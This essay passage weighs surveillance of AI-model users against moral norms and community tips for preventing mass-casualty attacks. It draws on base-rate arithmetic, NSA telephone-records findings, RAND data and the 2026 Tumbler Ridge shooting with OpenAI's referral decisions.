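People who are deluded or in crisis may already share everyone else's values. Andreas Lubitz, the Germanwings co-pilot, had a history of severe depression. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor recommended psychiatric hospital treatment. Lubitz stood to lose his licence and income if he admitted his illness, and he hid it from the airline. His doctors told nobody because of confidentiality rules. More condemnation of mass murder would probably not have stopped him, but making it less shameful and less damaging to pilots' careers to ask for help might have. Since 2021, European airlines have had to give pilots access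 to a peer support programme. Such crashes happen about once every seven years worldwide, so it will take decades to find out whether this works. A lonely person using an AI model at home has no such programme, and often no colleague who would notice that something was wrong.

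## What surveillance catches and what it costs

When someone plans an attack with an AI model, the company hosting it can scan the conversation even if the person's colleagues notice nothing. This gives surveillance an advantage over moral change, because it can stop people whose values nobody has managed to change. But either approach may fail to prevent a catastrophe if it misses a single attacker.

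### A thousand plotters among a billion users

Suppose a billion people use AI models and 1,000 of them are planning mass murder. A detector flags 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It finds 990 plotters, but it also flags about a million innocent people, so the chance that a flagged user is a plotter is

990 / (990 + 999,999) ≈ 0.1%

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When plotters are this rare, even a tiny error rate among innocent people produces far more false alarms than real finds. The million people wrongly flagged might include novelists, nurses, students of terrorism and people who were angry at an ex-husband that evening. That million comes from checking everyone once. If the detector checked everyone every month and made fresh mistakes each time, it would produce 12 million false alarms a year.

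Companies and police can reduce the number by checking in stages. Suppose human reviewers read the flagged conversations, dismiss 99 per cent of the innocent users and keep 95 per cent of the plotters. The police would then investigate the remaining people with the same success rates.

| Stage | Plotters still under suspicion | Innocent people still under suspicion | Chance that a suspect is a plotter |
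|---|---|---|---|
| Automated detector | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Human review | 941 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Police investigation | 893 | 100 | 90% |

The workload is manageable. At ten minutes each, a million reviews would take fewer than a hundred full-time employees a year. Police worldwide would have to investigate about 11,000 people, and the FBI alone has had more than 3,000 terrorism investigations open at once. The false alarms are mainly a problem for the innocent people whose private conversations a stranger reads, and for the 10,000 of them whom the police investigate.

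The plotters who escape are a bigger problem for public safety. Each stage misses some, and 107 of the 1,000 escape in total. This count is optimistic because the table assumes that the stages make mistakes independently. A reviewer who reads the same messages that misled the detector may well be misled too, so later stages need new information, such as the person's purchase records.

Watching fewer people helps the innocent most. Suppose the company monitors only the million users who ask detailed questions about growing and altering pathogens, and half of the plotters are among them. The same detector would find 495 plotters and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about a third of flagged users would be plotters, even before anyone read their conversations. The other 500 plotters would go unwatched. That may be acceptable if the aim is to prevent pandemics, because someone who needs a model's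 help to make a pathogen has to ask about pathogens. Narrower monitoring works less well for cyberattacks, where attackers and security staff ask many of the same questions.

### What the telephone records found

The best-documented test of mass surveillance in a democracy began soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of nearly every call handled by certain American telephone companies. The records contained the numbers, times and durations of calls, but not what anyone said. An analyst could search for a number only after one of 22 officials had found reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The search returned that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts that no other number shared, one search would bring in about a million people.

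After Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's telephone programme in June 2013, President Obama said that the agency's surveillance had averted at least 50 threats. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent federal agency with access to classified files, found no case in which the telephone programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. It also found no case in which the programme had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. The records mostly gave investigators further leads on people they already knew of, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection.

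Two of the board's five members disagreed with two of its twelve recommendations and with part of its analysis, according to its chairman's testimony to Congress (Medine 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). Defenders of the programme said it let investigators connect suspects faster. The government's main example was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. But New America's *Do NSA’s Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* reports that the FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before it began to tap his phone.

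New America, a think tank, also looked at how investigations of 225 people charged with terrorism in the United States since 2001 began. The telephone records helped to start at most 1.8 per cent of the cases. Surveillance of foreigners abroad under another law, Section 702, played a part in 4.4 per cent, and NSA surveillance of an unknown type in 1.3 per cent. PBS's *NSA surveillance doesn’t stop terrorism, report claims* puts the share that began with informants, community tips and targeted intelligence at 59.6 per cent. In 28 per cent of cases the public record does not show how the investigation began, and intelligence agencies have good reasons to hide their methods. But even if the NSA had started all of those, its share would be little more than a third.

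Section 702 lets the NSA collect what particular foreigners write and say. The oversight board judged it much more useful than bulk collection, concluding in a second report in July 2014 that it had helped to uncover and disrupt specific plots. The comparison favours targeted over bulk collection, although Section 702 also had the advantage of capturing what people said.

Because of that advantage, the failure of the telephone programme is weak evidence against monitoring AI users. A list of calls reveals networks, but someone who plots alone has none. A chatbot conversation may show exactly what the person wants to make, and AI can now read far more conversations than any agency could have hired people to read in 2013.

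### Most warnings come from other people

Jensen, Doody and colleagues (2023), in *The Mobilization Puzzle*, collected 1,433 crimes and threats by political extremists in the United States between 1990 and 2021. Their data show how the police first learned of the plots they foiled. For plots intended to kill or injure at least four people, the main sources were:

| How the police found out | Share of foiled mass-casualty plots |
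|---|---|
| Tips from the community | 33.0% |
| Informants and undercover agents | 24.8% |
| Separate criminal investigations | 13.7% |
| Social media | 9.9% |
| Tips from family and friends | 9.6% |
| Members of the plotters' own group | 4.3% |
| Police surveillance | 1.9% |

Family, friends and the wider community together account for 42.6 per cent. Informants and undercover agents are also a form of surveillance, but a narrow one, since the police usually send them after particular people or groups. Critics accuse the police of using them unfairly against minorities, and some of the plots might have come to nothing without an informant's encouragement.

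The pattern is even stronger for mass attacks in general. The research organization RAND studied 640 plots between 1995 and 2020 that endangered, or would have endangered, at least four people in a public place. According to a summary by Giving Compass, police or bystanders stopped more than half before anyone was hurt. Two-thirds of those were stopped because of a tip from the public, so tips stopped more than a third of all the plots. In one case, a grandmother called for help after finding her grandson's written plan to attack a school, with bombs under the bleachers and zip ties for the doors.

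These figures cover only the plots that somebody noticed and reflect the tools police had at the time, so they can't show how many more plots a better detector would have found. Tips work best against people who reveal their intentions. Jensen and colleagues found that plotters who expressed a threat or tried to recruit others were much less likely to succeed. A plotter who discusses the plan only with a privately run AI model may leave no evidence for a relative to find.

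Still, tips depend on two things that moral change can supply. First, the person who sees the warning signs has to think that reporting them is right, even when the suspect is a friend or a grandson. Giving Compass notes that people are much more likely to talk to a potential shooter themselves, or to do nothing, than to make a report, so a stronger norm of reporting could produce many more tips. Second, the person has to trust the police to respond sensibly, and RAND's *Key Takeaways for Preventing Attacks* recommends building trust with the public.

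### Whether trust makes people report

For his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*, the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who regarded the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to obey the law, and this mattered more than how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their sense of right and wrong mattered even more. They judged legitimacy largely by whether officials treated people fairly, even when the outcome went against them.

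That study covered laws against things like speeding, littering and petty shoplifting, so it gives little reason to think polite policing would deter a mass murderer. It is more relevant to the people around the murderer. In 2010 Tyler, Stephen Schulhofer and Aziz Huq published a survey of 300 Muslim Americans in New York. Those who thought the police made and carried out counterterrorism policy fairly were more willing to work with them and to report possible terrorist activity.

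Saying you would call the police is easier than calling them about your brother, and the survey cannot show that fair treatment made people more willing to call. Evidence about actual calls is less settled. Matthew Desmond, Andrew Papachristos and David Kirk found in 2016 that emergency calls from Black neighbourhoods in Milwaukee fell sharply after newspapers reported that police officers had beaten an unarmed man. Michael Zoorob later reanalysed the data and argued that the result depended on an unusual spike in calls before the story appeared.

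The New York police department's surveillance of Muslims put this cooperation at risk and gained little. After 2001 the department's Demographics Unit sent plainclothes officers into Muslim neighbourhoods to record where people ate, shopped and prayed. In 2012 the commander responsible testified that the unit's reports had not led to one terrorism investigation in his six years in charge. RAND's *Effective Police Work, Lack of Local Muslim Support Limit Danger* (2010) had credited the small number of home-grown jihadist attacks both to good intelligence and to American Muslims' lack of sympathy for violence. By treating a whole community as suspects, the police risked increasing sympathy for violence while gaining very little intelligence.

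A simple calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose tips stop 40 per cent of plots. A new surveillance system then stops a share s of the remainder, but people resent it so much that tips stop only 20 per cent. The share of plots that go ahead changes from 0.6 to

0.8 × (1 − s)

The system makes people safer only if it stops more than a quarter of the plots that tips miss, and it would have to stop more if the surveillance itself radicalized new attackers. If people trusted the system and kept reporting, stopping a quarter of those plots would reduce the share of all plots that succeed from 60 to 45 per cent. Norms and detection can therefore complement each other, but only if people think the detection is fair. Tyler's work makes that plausible but doesn't show how large the effect is.

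### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

AI companies now try to detect misuse themselves, and a mass shooting in Canada showed where this can fail. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, most of them at a school, then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that an automated system had flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required for a police referral. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account, which its system for catching banned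 users had missed. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) confirms that staff had considered contacting the police and decided against it.

The classifier therefore found the right person among hundreds of millions of users, and the reviewers considered the conversations serious enough for a ban. The system failed at the last step, when somebody had to decide whether a disturbing conversation reflected a real plan. The ban may have made things worse, because the user learned that the company was watching, but the company didn't alert anyone who could visit the house.

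OpenAI had relaxed its criteria by the time it wrote the letter. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to consider a referral, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account today. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. DW reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

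Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had to recognize the danger eight months in advance, possibly with no target or date, and then keep watching. Companies that lower their thresholds for referral also report more innocent people to the police. In the example of a billion users, a company that referred everyone its reviewers still suspected would report more than ten innocent people for every plotter.

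### What Canada did next

Politicians wanted AI companies to report more to the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when companies must do so. The federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reconsider whether the police should see each message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

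Owen and Hayes argued in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that Canada should immediately bring consumer chatbots under its planned online safety law. They noted that OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's conversations several times. Geist (2026) agreed that in hindsight a report would have done more good than a ban, but he opposed requiring companies to hand more of their users' conversations to the authorities. He was worried that a minister had needed a meeting with executives just to learn OpenAI's policies. He wanted the law to make companies publish such policies, and he thought the public should judge OpenAI by whether its process was sound and whether the company had followed it.

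Geist's proposal would not by itself have changed the decision of June 2025, because OpenAI says it applied its own threshold. But he has reason to be wary of mandatory reporting. A company that is penalized for failing to report an attacker, but not for reporting a hundred harmless people, will report almost everyone. American companies must already report child sexual abuse material they find, which helps explain the 20.5 million reports in 2024. Researchers at Stanford found that year that the police struggled to pick out the urgent ones. A workable rule would need a clear threshold and some penalty for companies that make careless referrals.

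The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would give companies that run chatbots a duty to act responsibly and would require crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of a Canadian AI safety group, called the bill an important first step but said its effectiveness would depend on the details.

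British Columbia also sued OpenAI in California in September, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). In February, OpenAI had said it had contacted the federal police with information. Later in the week of the lawsuit, Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

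### What a company cannot see

Even a company with good rules sees only what people do on its own service. Someone planning an attack can ask one company's model about chemistry and another's about ventilation systems, and neither company will see the whole plan. Some business customers also have contracts under which the developer does not keep their requests.

Open-weight models are the largest gap in surveillance. If 300 of the 1,000 plotters ran these models privately, the staged system would find about 625 of the remaining 700, and a total of about 375 would escape. The 300 would probably be the most careful and technically able, and so the most dangerous. Publicizing a company's monitoring makes this worse by encouraging plotters to go elsewhere, but if the monitoring were secret, no outsider could check it for abuse.

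Monitoring models that people run privately would require watching their computers or homes, as in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. Without that, the police would have to rely on what a plotter does away from the model, such as ordering DNA, probing a network or alarming a relative. Monitoring by AI companies is therefore most useful while the best hosted models can do dangerous things that open models cannot. Hosted models are currently some months ahead.

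### Silence, abuse and permanent rule

People who think they are being watched may avoid legal activities. The oversight board expected the telephone programme to have this effect on journalists' sources, whistleblowers and campaigners, who had reason to hide whom they called. Wikipedia traffic provides some evidence of the effect elsewhere. Jon Penney found in 2016 that visits to articles about terrorism dropped after Snowden's revelations.

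People could die if users stop confiding in chatbots. Some people tell a model about violent thoughts that frighten them, and might take its advice to see a doctor. If they expect to be reported to the police, they may tell nobody. Reporting users too readily could lead people in crisis to hide their illness, as the Germanwings pilot Andreas Lubitz did.

Officials may also misuse what they collect. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board saw no evidence of deliberate abuse in the NSA's telephone programme, where violations came mostly from the programme's size and technical complexity. But in 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported 12 cases over ten years in which staff had intentionally misused other surveillance powers, sometimes to spy on a partner or an ex. The FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, and in 1964 it sent him recordings with an anonymous letter that seemed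 to urge him to kill himself.

A surveillance programme with a narrow purpose can also end up being used to look up citizens. Section 702, which outperformed bulk collection, targets only foreigners abroad but also picks up their correspondence with Americans. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had improperly searched this data more than 278,000 times, including for information about protesters and donors to a congressional campaign.

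The worst possibility is the permanent regime that Bostrom warned about. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI surveillance gives states much more knowledge of the people within their borders and much more power over them. Past dictators needed many people to help them watch. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees in 1989, or one for every 180 citizens, and a vast network of informers. The regime collapsed that year anyway, partly because those expected to defend it did not fire on the crowds.

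AI could do most of the watching without human staff. This would weaken the norm against serving a tyrant, just as AI weakens the norm against helping a terrorist, because there would be fewer people whose refusal matters. Suppose a national monitoring system had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of coming under the control of a government that could use it to stay in power for ever. Over 50 years, the chance would be about 22 per cent. If permanent tyranny is about as bad as the catastrophe the system is meant to prevent, the system would have to lower the risk of that catastrophe by more than 22 percentage points over the same period to be worth building. Nobody knows the real annual figure, and it probably varies widely between countries.

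### Which costs come from watching everyone

Defenders of surveillance can reply that good design removes many of these dangers. Software can do the first check so that no person reads ordinary conversations. The company can delete whatever it doesn't flag, and the law can require police to get a warrant before learning who a user is. Several parties can share control of the system, as Bostrom suggested. The oversight board wanted independent lawyers to argue against the government in the secret court that approves surveillance programmes. It also thought the NSA's rules offered valuable protection, but that no rules could fully make up for the government holding nearly everyone's call records.

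False alarms come mainly from watching everyone, because their number grows with the number of innocent people in the system. Most of the chilling effect also comes from watching everyone, although a narrow system can still silence the group it watches, such as virologists or Muslims in New York. A government that wants to stay in power permanently needs wide coverage too, because it has to find opponents it doesn't yet know about. But officials can abuse any kind of monitoring. The FBI had chosen King as a target, so a narrower programme would not have protected him, though independent judges and penalties for the officials might have.

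Monitoring by AI companies resembles both targeted and mass surveillance. A classifier that looks only for help with pathogens has a narrow purpose, but it has to scan a huge number of conversations. Its operators could retrain it to look for political dissent, and users would notice no difference. Keeping its purpose narrow therefore requires outside auditors. They need to be able to inspect what the classifier flags, test it with made-up conversations from plotters and dissidents, and publish how many users the company reported and how many of them turned out to be harmless.
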